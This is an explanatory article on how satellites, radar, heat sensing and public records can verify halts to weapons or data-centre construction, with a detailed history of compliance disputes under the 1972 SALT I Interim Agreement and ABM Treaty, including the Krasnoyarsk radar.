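# Verifying a Halt to Weapons or AI Compute Construction by Remote Observation

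## How construction is watched from a distance

Remote verification of a construction freeze means judging from outside whether a government or company has kept a promise to stop building something. A freeze, or halt, is a declared stop to starting, continuing or expanding a defined kind of construction. Governments have announced freezes on missile silos, nuclear reactors, artificial islands and coal-fired power plants, and some recent proposals would extend the idea to large AI data centres. The people who check these promises often have no right to inspect the site, so they rely on satellite images, radar, heat measurements and public records.

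Remote monitoring of construction grew out of the nuclear rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. In the 1940s and 1950s neither country could look at the other's weapons programme, and the only safe assumption about the adversary was the worst case, according to lecture slides from Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. Both countries flew reconnaissance satellites from the early 1960s, and the pictures replaced some of that guesswork. Treaties call a state's own remote collection systems its national technical means, and since 1972 the main nuclear arms agreements between the two countries have barred each side from interfering with the other's. Commercial satellites later let academics, journalists and campaign groups do similar monitoring, known as open-source analysis, using commercial imagery, permits, company statements and other public material.

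Verifying a freeze is difficult because observers have to establish that something is not happening. A clear image of a new shaft can show that a state has broken its promise, but no single image can confirm that it has kept it, since work may be going on under a roof or in a place that nobody photographed. The strength of the evidence from an empty search depends on how likely the search was to detect construction. If an observer initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a state is building in secret, and the search had a 90 per cent chance of detecting it, finding nothing lowers the observer's estimate to about 2 per cent. If the search had only a 50 per cent chance of detecting it, the estimate falls to about 11 per cent.

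### Sharpness and coverage

Most of the evidence comes from optical images, which record reflected sunlight. Their resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers, so a smaller figure means a sharper picture. Sentinel-2, a European satellite mission with free data, has a best resolution of 10 m, which is enough to show cleared land, a new road or a large building, but not a lorry. At 3 m, roughly the resolution of the daily images from the American company Planet Labs, separate buildings and long trenches become distinct, but a lorry is still only about one pixel wide. At 30 cm a lorry covers about 8 by 40 pixels, and an analyst can count cranes and trace the outline of a foundation.

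The image sharpness an analyst needs depends on the task. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025), a proposal for nuclear arms control by satellite, reprints rules of thumb that the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency published in 1996. In these rules, detection means noticing that a kind of object is present. General identification determines the object's type, and precise identification distinguishes variants within that type. Description covers dimensions, layout and counts, and technical analysis is the detailed study of particular equipment.

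| Target | Detection | General identification | Precise identification | Description | Technical analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 10–20 m | 5 m | 1 m | 0.6 m | 0.4 m |
| Missile sites | 3 m | 1.5 m | 0.6 m | 0.3 m | 0.045 m |
| Vehicles | 1.5 m | 0.6 m | 0.3 m | 0.06 m | 0.0045 m |

These figures are old and approximate, and they concern what an analyst can make out in a single image. A series of images may reveal a building site at a coarser resolution, because change is easier to notice than shape. The figures do show the limits of commercial imagery, since at 30 cm an outsider can describe a missile site but cannot examine the equipment on it. Governments have had sharper images. In 2019 President Trump posted a classified photograph of a failed Iranian launch, and outside analysts worked out that it probably came from an American KH-11 reconnaissance satellite with a resolution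 of 10 cm or better. Morić and Korda think the gap is narrowing. Two commercial suppliers sell images that software has sharpened to what they describe as the equivalent of 15 cm, and in 2021 US regulators licensed a third, Albedo, to sell images in the 10 cm range.

Satellites that take sharp images photograph only a narrow strip at a time. WorldView Legion, a group of six satellites belonging to the American company Vantor (formerly Maxar), reaches 34 cm resolution when looking straight down and photographs a strip 10 km wide (Polar Geospatial Center, *Vantor Satellite Constellation*). Sentinel-2, whose images are coarser, photographs a strip 294 km wide (Gascon 2025, *Statut et Perspectives de la Mission Sentinel-2*). Vantor (2026) reports that its fleet can photograph more than 3.5 million square kilometres a day in the 30 cm class. At that rate, photographing the Earth's 149 million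 square kilometres of land once would take about six weeks of perfect weather. In practice, customers point these satellites at places they already care about.

### Passes, cloud and darkness

Revisit time is the interval between consecutive opportunities to image the same place. For Sentinel-2, it is five days at the equator with two satellites. Planet Labs images all land every day, according to Asianet Newsable's *Planet Labs CEO Says Geopolitical Shifts, AI Are Reshaping Space Business* (2026). Vantor advertises up to 15 passes a day over one location from its ten satellites, and it plans another fleet with 40 cm-class resolution that would allow an image as often as every 15 minutes. Usable images may be less frequent than these figures suggest, because clouds can hide the site during a pass.

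In a hypothetical example, a satellite passes over a site six times a month, about the Sentinel-2 rate, and the sky is clear on 40 per cent of passes. If the passes are independent, the chance that all six are cloudy is 0.6⁶, or a little under 5 per cent, so the chance of at least one clear image in the month is about 95 per cent. The chance of at least two, enough to measure change within the month, is about 77 per cent.

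That calculation treats each pass as an independent chance of a clear image, but cloud comes in spells, and a wet season can cover a site for weeks. If the weather in the example changed only once, at mid-month, the six passes would amount to two independent chances, and the probability of a clear image would fall from 95 to 64 per cent. If one spell lasted all month, it would be 40 per cent. For the same reason, adding satellites helps less than proportionally, since fifteen passes on one overcast day are close to a single chance. Sentinel-2's five-day revisit was meant to yield cloud-free products only every 15 to 30 days over Europe and Africa, according to eoPortal, a directory of Earth observation missions.

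Such gaps matter less for construction because it is slow. The satellite in the example would pass twelve times during a stage of work that lasts two months, and the chance of missing the work every time is about 0.2 per cent, or somewhat higher where cloud lingers. Short events are easier to miss. Morić and Korda cite a Sandia National Laboratories estimate from 2000 that loading a missile into a Russian silo took roughly 12 hours. A satellite that returned every five days would have a one in ten chance of passing during that time, before allowing for cloud. Satellite orbits are also predictable, so a state could time a short operation to fall between passes, though it could hardly do so with an excavation.

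### Radar, heat and paper records

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) can image a site through cloud and at night, because the satellite sends its own microwave pulses to the ground and records the echoes. Metal and hard edges return strong (high-amplitude) echoes, so vehicles, cranes and steel frames stand out. Each echo also has a phase, which depends on the distance between the satellite and the ground. Comparing the phase patterns from two passes along nearly the same path shows where the surface has been disturbed, because the patterns match only where it has stayed the same.

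Change detection compares images of one place over time to find what has altered. Its most sensitive form, coherent change detection, compares the phase of radar signals. Morić and Korda show tracks that military vehicles left over a few days in fields near Yelnya, in western Russia, before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and vehicle movements detected at an electricity substation in Alberta from two radar passes in May 2023. In both cases, the satellite did not need to be overhead while the vehicles were moving. With a longer series of images, the method can measure ground movement down to millimetres, including the subsidence that underground work may cause. How well it works depends on the surface. Compacted sand keeps a stable radar pattern until someone drives over it, but crops, rain and snow alter the pattern by themselves and can produce false alarms.

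Radar also trades sharpness for coverage. Sentinel-1, the European radar counterpart of Sentinel-2, can resolve detail down to 5 m or cover a strip up to 400 km wide, depending on its mode (eoPortal). In November 2026, Jewett reported in *Iceye's Fifth Generation SAR Satellite Built for 11cm Resolution* that the Finnish company Iceye had announced a satellite designed for 11 cm resolution. Radar images lack colour, take training to read and do not show what is under a roof.

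Thermal sensors record the heat that surfaces emit. They are mainly useful for checking whether a finished plant is running, because a reactor, power station or large data centre has to shed heat through cooling towers, fans or warm water. The free thermal images from the American Landsat satellites have a resolution of about 100 m, which is enough to show a plume of warm water in a river but too coarse for most single buildings. Clouds also block thermal sensors. Heat is good evidence that a plant is active, though it does not show what the plant is for. A plant that looks cold may be unfinished, idle, shut for maintenance or running at a level too low to register. Most of a construction project produces no heat worth measuring, so thermal images add little to a check on whether building has stopped.

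Records can reveal planned construction before any image does. A developer in an open country usually needs land, a building permit, an environmental review and a grid connection before bulldozers arrive, and may order turbines or large transformers years ahead. Electricity data can later show that a site has begun to draw power. The value of these records depends on how open the country is. *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025) gives an example from outside construction. In 1991 and 1992 the United States and Russia each pledged to take nuclear weapons off their surface ships, with no inspections. Outsiders can be certain that the United States did so, because its military planning and purchasing are open to scrutiny. They have reason to believe that Russia did too, but with significantly lower confidence, because the Russian process is opaque. Even where records are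 available, a permit shows only that someone intends to build, and many permitted projects never go ahead.

### From bare ground to a working plant

Large projects tend to go through the same visible stages. Crews first clear the vegetation and lay an access road, often adding a fence and a camp for workers. They excavate, piling the spoil beside the hole. They pour foundations, whose outline shows the plan of the building, and then use cranes to raise a steel or concrete frame. The roof then hides the interior. Power lines, a substation, pipes and cooling equipment follow, though on many sites this work overlaps with the structural work. Once the site is operating, traffic, lit car parks, steam and heat appear.

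The first stages of construction are the easiest to see because they turn a wide area from green to brown, last for weeks or months, and happen in the open with machinery that is hard to disguise. Even a structure as small as a missile silo disturbs a lot of ground. The American Minuteman silos were about 24 m deep and 7.6 m across, and digging one produced around 1,100 cubic metres of earth, by Morić and Korda's figures. Heaped 2 m deep, that earth would cover some 550 square metres, or 5 to 6 pixels at 10 m resolution, about 60 at 3 m and about 6,000 at 30 cm. The disturbed ground around the hole covers an even larger area. Morić and Korda conclude that hiding silo construction from imagery analysts is extraordinarily hard, even on a small scale.

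The early stages of construction also reveal the least about a site's purpose. A levelled field with a trench across it could become a warehouse, a factory or a weapons plant. The features that would identify it, such as an unusual foundation, a heavy shield wall or an outsized cooling system, are built later or end up hidden under the roof. Waiting for them gives an observer more certainty but less time to respond, while an alarm raised at the first bulldozer will often be false.

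What counts as a violation depends on the wording of the freeze. If it covers only new sites, observers mainly look for freshly cleared land. If it bars further work on sites already under way, they need a dated record of how far each site had progressed on the day the freeze began, which makes archived images valuable. Signs that work has stopped include the removal of cranes, weeds on the spoil heaps and a frame that looks the same from one season to the next. But a shortage of money or a hard winter can produce the same signs as compliance. A ban on adding equipment inside a completed building is the hardest to check, because the work may change nothing that a satellite can record.

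### Known sites, unknown sites and interiors

Watching a site whose coordinates are already known is the easiest job for remote observers. The analyst can buy the sharpest images and build a baseline of ordinary activity. In treaty terms these are declared sites, which a party has listed under an agreement. In *Strengthening Nuclear Test Ban Monitoring and Verification*, Shin, Richard and colleagues (2024) used commercial images and other open sources to follow developments at four nuclear test sites, in North Korea, the United States, Russia and China, from July 2023 to March 2024.

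Finding an undeclared site calls for different images than watching a known one. Trajectory Magazine's *Land Use for Nonproliferation Applications* notes that searching with high-resolution images is expensive, and that an analyst may hesitate to spend scarce resources on remote places where there turns out to be nothing. Frequent, moderate-resolution images suit the search better, with high-resolution images kept for following up. Will Marshall, the chief executive of Planet Labs, similarly says that earlier satellites looked only at things people already knew to look at. His company sells the frequent images, but the coverage calculations above support his point.

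Besides its cost, a search produces false alarms, which can outnumber real detections when violations are rare. In another invented example, a search turns up 1,000 candidate sites, of which 5 are violations. The screening method flags 90 per cent of the violations and 2 per cent of the innocent sites. It will find 4 or 5 of the violations but also flag about 20 innocent sites, so fewer than one flagged site in five is a real violation, although the method sounds accurate. With 10,000 candidates and the same 5 violations, the false alarms rise to about 200.

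A second look sharply reduces false alarms. If a sharper image or a search of permits had the same error rates as the first screening, and its mistakes were unrelated, fewer than one false alarm would remain beside about four real sites. Mistakes are often related, however. A factory that resembled a weapons plant in a 3 m resolution image may well resemble one at 30 cm. Even with 90 per cent detection at each site, the chance of catching all five violations is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, so the search would miss at least one about two times in five.

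The hardest thing to determine remotely is what goes on inside a building, and better cameras help less with this than with other tasks. Even with hatches open, the contents can be unclear. Morić and Korda discuss an image of a submarine at 30 cm resolution, with its missile tubes uncovered, in which the round shapes inside could be loaded missile canisters or protective seals. When a roof is closed, analysts have to infer what happens beneath it from what goes in and comes out, such as vehicles, fuel, electricity, water or heat. Outsiders estimate a data centre's power use this way. These inferences require a model of what such a plant normally looks like, and they are weakest where a builder has departed from the norm.

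### Monitoring, verification and "in time to respond"

These observations alone cannot establish whether a state has kept its word. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) distinguishes monitoring from verification. Monitoring is the collection of data on another country's forces and activities, which states do with or without a treaty. Verification uses that data to assess whether the country is complying with an agreement, so it depends on the agreement's text. The 2002 Moscow Treaty capped American and Russian deployed warheads but never defined which warheads counted, and the Congressional Research Service concluded that even data from an older treaty could not verify it. A freeze on "construction" that left the word undefined would have the same problem, even with good images.

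The last step is a political judgement. Patton and Podvig observe that the same facts may lead to an accusation or to quiet consultations, depending on the politics of the moment. Hafemeister describes an example in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, a 1987 dispute over Soviet nuclear tests. American agencies had to decide whether Soviet underground tests had exceeded an agreed limit on explosive power, and the answer depended on a correction for the different geology of the two countries' test sites. Six agencies split three to three, and President Reagan broke the tie by charging a "likely" violation. His successor withdrew the charge in 1990, after measurements made at the Soviet site. Hafemeister was the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing in 1987 and was on the losing side, so his complaint that the process was politicised is a participant's view, though the reversal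 itself is not in doubt.

Because verification cannot be certain, American officials needed a standard for how much was enough. During the arms talks of the 1970s they called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they had high confidence of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. The Reagan administration thought this too lax and asked for "effective verification", which was also meant to catch lesser violations that called for a political response. Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, gave the best-known definition in the hearings on the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. His definition, which Hafemeister reproduces from a Senate report, requires the United States to be able to detect any militarily significant breach "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit". In 1992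 Secretary of State James Baker added that a regime should also reveal patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk. Fetter (1998) restates the core of the standard almost unchanged in a paper on reducing nuclear arsenals.

In a December 1987 speech, which the CIA kept in a file released as *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), Nitze accepted that under this standard the Soviet Union might hide a missile somewhere on its territory. But he argued that it could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without being noticed, and that without those things it would have no force that mattered. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that William Colby, a former CIA director, made the same case to senators, saying that one or several weapons could be hidden but not an effective military force.

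The argument was soon tested. In early 1990 the United States learned that three Eastern European countries held SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty obliged the Soviet Union to destroy. By Hafemeister's account there were 72 of them, and the United States found out when East Germany announced that it was eliminating its share. Washington accused Moscow of bad faith but went ahead with the next arms treaty. This could be read as a success for the standard, because 72 missiles did not alter the military balance, or as a warning about how much can go unnoticed even with on-site inspections. It did little to reassure critics, who had long doubted that the United States would respond even to violations it detected. Such arguments seldom end, and the preface to Allan Krass's 1985 book *Verification: How Much Is Enough?* suggests this is because disagreements about verification often conceal disagreements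 about whether arms control is desirable at all.

Missiles on lorries are a poor guide to construction, though. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) lists, among the first questions for any verification plan, whether the prohibited items are big and immovable or small and mobile. Building sites are big and immovable, and they take a long time to finish, so "in time to respond" has a fairly concrete meaning. If a plant takes three years to build and observers recognise it in the sixth month, other governments have two and a half years to protest, bargain or start building their own. If observers recognise it only when the power lines go in, those governments may have a few months.

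Whether a hidden site is militarily significant depends on what is being built and what weapons the country already has. One extra silo adds little to an arsenal of a thousand, while one hidden reactor could give a country without nuclear weapons the material for its first bomb. A search that would miss one site in ten might therefore be good enough for a silo freeze between two large nuclear powers but inadequate for a reactor freeze in a state without nuclear weapons.

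## The 1972 limits on Soviet and American silos and radars

SALT I, the first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union, ended in Moscow on 26 May 1972 with two agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which had no expiry date, restricted defences against nuclear missiles. The Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range nuclear missile launchers for five years while the two governments negotiated a fuller limit. Neither agreement provided for inspections, so each side had to rely on its own satellites and listening posts to judge whether the other had stopped building.

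### What the two sides promised

In Article I of the Interim Agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to start building additional fixed, land-based launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after 1 July 1972. An ICBM meant a ballistic missile with a range longer than the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of the continental Soviet Union. For modern missiles, a fixed launcher was a silo, an underground shaft that holds one missile ready to fire. The Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* contains the text and the negotiators' attached statements, which settle several points that Article I leaves open.

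The agreement let each side finish launchers already under active construction, and the Soviet Union had about 90 silos in progress when it signed. The agreement gave no figure for either side's ICBM launchers. The United States had 1,054, all operational, and American intelligence put the Soviet total, finished and unfinished, at 1,618. In practice, the freeze relied on this American estimate, and any silo that analysts could not match to their mid-1972 inventory would look like a violation.

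The negotiators also agreed that neither side would "significantly" increase the dimensions of its silos when modernising them, and that this meant no more than 10 to 15 per cent. The wording left unclear whether the limit applied to one dimension or to both. A silo that grows 15 per cent in both depth and width gains about 52 per cent in volume, since 1.15³ is 1.52. Paul Nitze, a member of the negotiating team, told Congress that the allowance applied to one dimension only, but a silo that grew 15 per cent in width alone would still hold 32 per cent more. The rule was also harder to check than the ban on new silos, because analysts had to measure silos to within a metre or so rather than just detect them. For a shaft the size of an American Minuteman silo, about 7.6 m across, the permitted widening is 1.1 m.

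Under Article V, each side would use its national technical means to verify the other's compliance, would not interfere with the other's means, and would not use "deliberate concealment measures" that impeded verification. The ban on concealment did not require either side to change its current practices in construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul. The ABM Treaty contains the same provisions. They protected reconnaissance satellites without naming them, which suited two governments that did not publicly admit to having any. According to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, the head of NASA proposed in 1969 that the United States build an openly acknowledged satellite for treaty verification so that the secret ones could stay secret, but the Nixon administration did not take up the idea.

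### Why the limit fell on silos

American planners first wanted to limit missiles. The Soviet Union rejected a 1964 proposal to freeze delivery vehicles, citing the extensive on-site inspection it would have required. Sidney Graybeal, a former CIA missile analyst who later handled compliance disputes for the United States, told the Senate that Soviet inferiority in missiles was probably another reason. Around 1966 the planners turned to launchers, because satellites could monitor them more easily than missiles. Unlike silos, missiles can be moved by rail or stored in sheds.

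By 1972 the United States could search for silos by satellite. Its CORONA satellites, which first returned film in August 1960, covered large areas at low resolution, and from 1963 the GAMBIT satellites took detailed pictures of places CORONA had found. In 1968 American analysts reported that the Soviet Union had established no new ICBM complexes in the past year, reasoning that CORONA would have shown them. HEXAGON, which began flying in June 1971, was designed to combine CORONA's coverage with detail close to GAMBIT's.

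Digging a silo left traces that satellites could detect. Morić and Korda estimate that one Minuteman silo required digging out 1,100 cubic metres of earth. That would make about 110 lorry loads of 10 cubic metres each, and more in practice, because soil swells when dug. A field of 150 such silos would yield about 165,000 cubic metres. A builder could put a tent over the hole, but would still have to hide the spoil, the road and the months of traffic, and the tent itself might breach Article V. Outside analysts later found China's new silo fields by the same kind of disturbance.

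Warheads offered no comparable sign, since a closed silo looks the same whether its missile carries one warhead or several. The negotiators considered a ban on testing missiles with multiple warheads, which would have meant monitoring what each rocket released in space. But American reconnaissance satellites also released objects in space, because they returned their film in capsules, up to four on a HEXAGON. Lew Allen, an officer at the National Reconnaissance Office, the secret agency that ran the satellites, reported in 1969 that he could not reliably distinguish the capsules from warheads by their time and place of release, drag, weight or propulsion. The Interim Agreement did not restrict multiple warheads.

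The agency's officers also worried that negotiators expected too much of the satellites, and one wrote of trying to moderate the "patent optimism" in draft studies. The agency had a stake in the matter, since arguments about treaty verification had helped save HEXAGON from cancellation in 1969, but it had no obvious motive to understate what its satellites could do. The optimism proved more justified for counting silos than for almost anything else in the agreement.

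The SS-19, a new Soviet missile, exposed a weakness in limiting what could be counted. The agreement barred the conversion of launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the Soviet negotiators had refused to define "heavy". The American delegation stated on its own that it would treat as heavy any missile significantly larger than the largest light one then in service. By early 1975 the Soviet Union was replacing the SS-11, which had a volume of 69 cubic metres, with the SS-19, which had about 100. This increased the capacity that Washington cared about by nearly half, but it did not break the agreement, because the silos, which satellites could observe, stayed within the 15 per cent allowance for growth. At a meeting recorded in a document at the Ford Library, William Colby, then director of the CIA, said that the agreement capped the growth of silos, "but we didn't define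 missile size". The Americans raised the matter without success until the SALT II talks, which settled on a dividing line based on a missile's launch weight and the weight it could deliver.

### Launch-control posts that looked like silos

The two governments set up a Standing Consultative Commission in December 1972 to deal with questions of compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". It met privately in Geneva at least twice a year. American intelligence analysts passed suspicious findings to a group drawn from several departments, and the President decided whether to raise them.

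The State Department published an account of these disputes in February 1978 and another edition in July 1979. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee reprinted the later edition in *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). By then the Carter administration wanted senators to approve SALT II, so the document is partly a defence. But most of its facts match those in an earlier Pentagon paper, which the White House aide James Connor forwarded as *SALT Compliance* (1976).

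The dispute most directly about the freeze began in early 1973, when American analysts saw the Soviet Union starting additional silos of an unfamiliar design at its missile fields. If the silos were for missiles, they broke Article I. President Nixon raised them with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in Washington that June, and the two governments then exchanged diplomatic notes. The Soviet government replied that the shafts were hardened launch-control posts, from which crews would fire the missiles in neighbouring silos. Some officials in Washington had already guessed this but could not confirm it.

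More of these shafts appeared near older control posts during 1973 and 1974. American intelligence came to believe the Soviet explanation as evidence accumulated, but there was still a worry that the Soviet Union might one day convert the shafts into launchers. If the pattern spread to the whole Soviet missile force, there would be about 150 of them, or about 9 per cent of the estimated launcher total. The United States raised the question at a special session of the commission in January 1975. It was still unresolved a year later, because analysts had found no feature that would rule out conversion and the Soviet side would not make a visible design change to rule it out. In early 1977, four years after the first sighting, the United States closed the matter on the grounds that the shafts were in use as control posts.

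The satellites found the digging promptly, but it took four years to establish its purpose. John Behuncik's objections in the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) deserve some weight. He noted reports that the shafts were cylindrical, with doors that could be blown off and the kind of suspension used in launchers. He also asked whether the Soviet Union had properly dismantled the old control posts, because if it had not, the new ones might have another purpose. The State Department's account does not answer that question. But Behuncik thought it implausible that the Soviet Union would risk installing 150 illegal missiles, because a programme of that size could not escape detection.

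### Covers, nets and shelters

During 1974 American analysts noticed a marked increase in Soviet concealment of strategic weapons work. The Soviet Union had put up covers at missile test ranges, apparently for a new mobile missile, as well as a cover over equipment at an ABM test range and covers over hull sections of submarines under construction. When the United States complained in early 1975, the Soviet side replied that none of this broke the agreements, that its shipyards had always worked this way, and that American yards covered their submarines too. By April the Americans had concluded that some of the practices had stopped and that concealment was no longer expanding, so they dropped the complaint. The State Department's view was that the covers had never prevented it from verifying the limits.

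That answer depended on the exemption in Article V, where the Heritage Foundation paper is at its strongest. The article exempted current practices, so a cover that predated 1972 was lawful however much it hid. Behuncik argued that the exemption made the central provisions on verification practically worthless, and asked whether an end to the "expanding pattern" meant that the existing concealment would continue. He was right about the wording of the clause, but the exemption did limited damage because the covers he emphasised were mainly at shipyards and test ranges and did not hide excavation at the missile fields.

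In early 1977, Soviet crews put a large net over a test silo they were converting. The United States protested that the net could hide a change in the silo's dimensions. Checking that part of the freeze depended on measurement. The Soviets denied that the agreement applied to this work but removed the net. Behuncik suspected that they did so only when they no longer needed it.

Graybeal called only one Soviet complaint legitimate, and it concerned the shelters that American crews put over Minuteman silos. Since 1962 the crews had used shelters of 300 or 700 square feet to keep off the weather. In about 1973 they switched to prefabricated ones of about 2,700 square feet (250 square metres) for a programme to strengthen the silos. Between four and twelve of these stood at any one time, each for between ten days and four weeks. Each had more than five times the area of a hole 7.6 m across (about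 45 square metres), so a Soviet analyst could not have seen whether the crews were widening the silo underneath.

Moscow raised the issue of the shelters through diplomatic channels in 1973 and in the commission in January 1975. Washington answered that they let concrete cure and welds hold. In early 1977 it cut their size by nearly half, but each still covered more than twice the area of the hole, and Moscow complained that they continued to hinder its satellites. In November 1978 Moscow also objected that the shelters made it harder to tell silos for the single-warhead Minuteman II from those for the Minuteman III, which carried several. The United States stopped using them in May 1979, and both sides agreed to ban such shelters in SALT II. The dispute had lasted six years, longer than the one over the Soviet control posts. The evidence suggests that the Americans were telling the truth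 throughout, but the shelters still obstructed the satellites' view.

An alarm over the other half of Article V, the ban on interference, ended sooner. In October and November 1975, an American early-warning satellite detected intense radiation sources in the Soviet Union, and some analysts feared that the Soviets were using lasers to blind it. The U.S. government concluded within months that the satellite had seen fires from broken gas pipelines. Behuncik was unconvinced, citing reports that the energy was 10 to 1,000 times that of a missile launch or a natural fire. But the satellite kept working, and the State Department never raised the events with Moscow as a violation.

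### Old launchers that came down late

The only breach that American officials acknowledged in these disputes concerned dismantling old missile launchers. The Interim Agreement let the Soviet Union have more than 740 launchers on modern submarines, up to a limit of 950, if it dismantled one older launcher for each one above 740. Under procedures that the commission completed in July 1974, dismantling had to start when the replacement submarine began sea trials and finish within four months. The aim was to make restoring an old launcher take at least as long as building a new one.

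In 1975 American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to report that it had exceeded the limit by 6 launchers, but the Soviets reported 23. Raymond McCrory of the CIA told the senators that his analysts had warned that one more submarine might have gone to sea, and that they later confirmed the Soviet figure. In this case the Soviet declaration was more accurate than the American estimate. The Soviet Union was still within the rules because it had begun dismantling 34 old launchers by then.

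By early 1976 the Soviet Union was due to have dismantled 51 launchers, but it missed the deadline for 41 of them. American analysts had seen that the work would be late, and Soviet officials admitted it before Washington could raise the matter. They promised to finish by 1 June and agreed to send no more replacement submarines on sea trials until they had. The State Department reported that they met both conditions. The columnist Jack Anderson, citing intelligence documents, wrote that the work continued until October. The declassified hearing transcript does not settle the contradiction, because the testifying officials' detailed replies remain deleted.

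Graybeal called the missed deadline a clear violation of the commission's procedures and the only violation he knew of. He did not think the Soviet Union ever had more working launchers than the agreement allowed, since the launchers that missed the deadline were already in pieces. Senator Edmund Muskie asked whether breaking rules meant to enforce the treaty was not at least a technical breach of the treaty itself. McCrory left that to the lawyers, and Graybeal said only that the procedures were legally binding.

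In 1975 Moscow also complained about 177 Atlas and Titan-I launchers that the United States had retired by the end of 1966, before the agreement, and had not destroyed to the later standard. It argued that they could be revived faster than new ones could be built. By then most belonged to private owners or local governments, and Senator Frank Church recalled that one silo in Idaho held pesticides. Graybeal pointed out that the Russians could look up the sales in county records or visit the sites. Robert Buchheim, his successor, agreed, but said that they would never accept public records as verification and would insist on what their satellites could show. The Soviet Union had no equivalent records to offer the Americans. SALT II excluded the 177 launchers by name.

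### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty similarly limited radars by regulating features that a satellite could see. Large radars can give early warning of an attack, which both sides wanted to allow, or track incoming warheads and direct interceptors at them, which is central to missile defence. The two kinds are hard to tell apart, so Article VI permitted new early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. Location and orientation were among the main ways to distinguish the two kinds, along with operating frequency and design (Arms Control Wonk, 2019). Large radars also take years to build, so their construction would be the first sign of a nationwide defence.

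In July 1983 an American satellite detected a radar deep in Siberia, near the city of Krasnoyarsk and not far from Soviet missile bases. American analysts judged that it had been under construction for several years and that planning must have begun at least five years earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. The building was ten storeys tall, and the United States' failure to find it sooner is the most serious failure of detection in the record of the two agreements. Analysts who expected warning radars on the coasts and borders may have had little reason to search the interior, though the sources do not establish this.

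The Soviet government said that the station was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. A classified American report of 1984 rejected this on the grounds that the radar closed the last gap in Soviet warning coverage and could not track space launches, according to The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*. The Soviets may have chosen an inland site because a radar on the Pacific coast would have had to stand in remote country. The CIA was more cautious about what the radar could do. In The New York Times' *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (1986), agency officials described it as an early-warning radar whose data could also feed a missile defence.

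The radar's legality did not depend on that question. On 24 December 1986 a Soviet official, Vitaly Katayev, wrote in an internal note, published by George Washington University, that the radar did contradict Article VI, because its antenna faced across Soviet territory to cover the north-east. His government continued to tell the Americans that the station was for space tracking. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported that Jane's Defence Weekly had printed a picture of the site in April 1987, issued by a Swedish company, Space Media Network, that appeared to support the American charge. People outside government could now check the violation, which they had previously had to take on governments' word.

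In September 1987 three members of Congress, Bob Carr, Thomas Downey and Jim Moody, became the first Westerners to visit the site. Downey called the visit an extraordinary step in building confidence. The Los Angeles Times (1987) also quoted a warning against drawing conclusions from a single visit when Moscow wanted good publicity before a meeting of foreign ministers. Time's *Dueling Satellites* reported that the visit added little to what Washington knew, because American satellite pictures were already very detailed. The Soviet Union meanwhile said the United States was breaching the treaty by modernising its radars in Greenland and at Fylingdales in England.

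In October 1989, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted to the Soviet parliament that the station violated the treaty and that the leadership had known this for some time. According to the Los Angeles Times (1989), he said the government had first tried to persuade the Americans that the station was for space research, then handed it to the Academy of Sciences, and finally understood that it was in the wrong place. Katayev's note shows that at least one official had understood this nearly three years earlier. By the time Shevardnadze spoke, the government had decided to dismantle the station, despite complaints that seem to have come from the military.

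The Soviet confession came six years after a satellite discovered the radar. The radar's position and the direction it faced had been visible for most of that time, but Soviet policy did not change until 1989. Whether the Americans detected the radar in time to respond has a mixed answer. By 1983 they had lost several years' warning, but analysts did not expect the radar to operate before 1987, and a single radar cannot provide a defence without interceptors. It never entered service.

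### The sceptics' case and the reply

Behuncik, writing five years before the radar was discovered, did not rely on proof of outright cheating. He argued that the Soviet Union read agreements for their loopholes, that the United States mistook its own unilateral statements for shared understandings, and that small evasions could add up even if each was too minor to punish. He added that the Soviet Union might have done things of similar or greater importance in places that American monitoring had missed, so a list of detected incidents, all harmlessly resolved, could not show that the agreement was working. Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, quotes the reconnaissance expert Amrom Katz making the same point: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden."

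Graybeal and Buchheim conceded part of this. Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the "spirit" of an agreement meant little to Moscow, that only the letter counted, and that silence in reply to an American statement was not consent. Buchheim offered a narrower defence, saying that in every case the United States had raised, either the Soviet practice had stopped or new information had removed the concern, and that none of the practices had affected the strategic balance. One of these cases gives the critics some support. The Soviet Union had used an air-defense radar in missile tests, which might have breached the ABM Treaty. It stopped after the United States objected in 1975, but by Behuncik's account it had already run more than a dozen tests, enough to collect the data it wanted. Stopping a practice does not undo what was learned from it, so it is a better remedy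 for construction, where an unfinished building is of no use.

Graybeal argued that Moscow had little incentive to cheat in secret, because there was always some risk of being caught and secrecy would delay a weapon, raise its cost and leave it less thoroughly tested. He did not believe that Moscow would sign an agreement that it needed to break to reach its military goals. Krasnoyarsk counts against this judgement about Soviet motives, because the Soviet leadership built a large, illegal radar there, apparently to avoid the trouble of building it where the treaty allowed.

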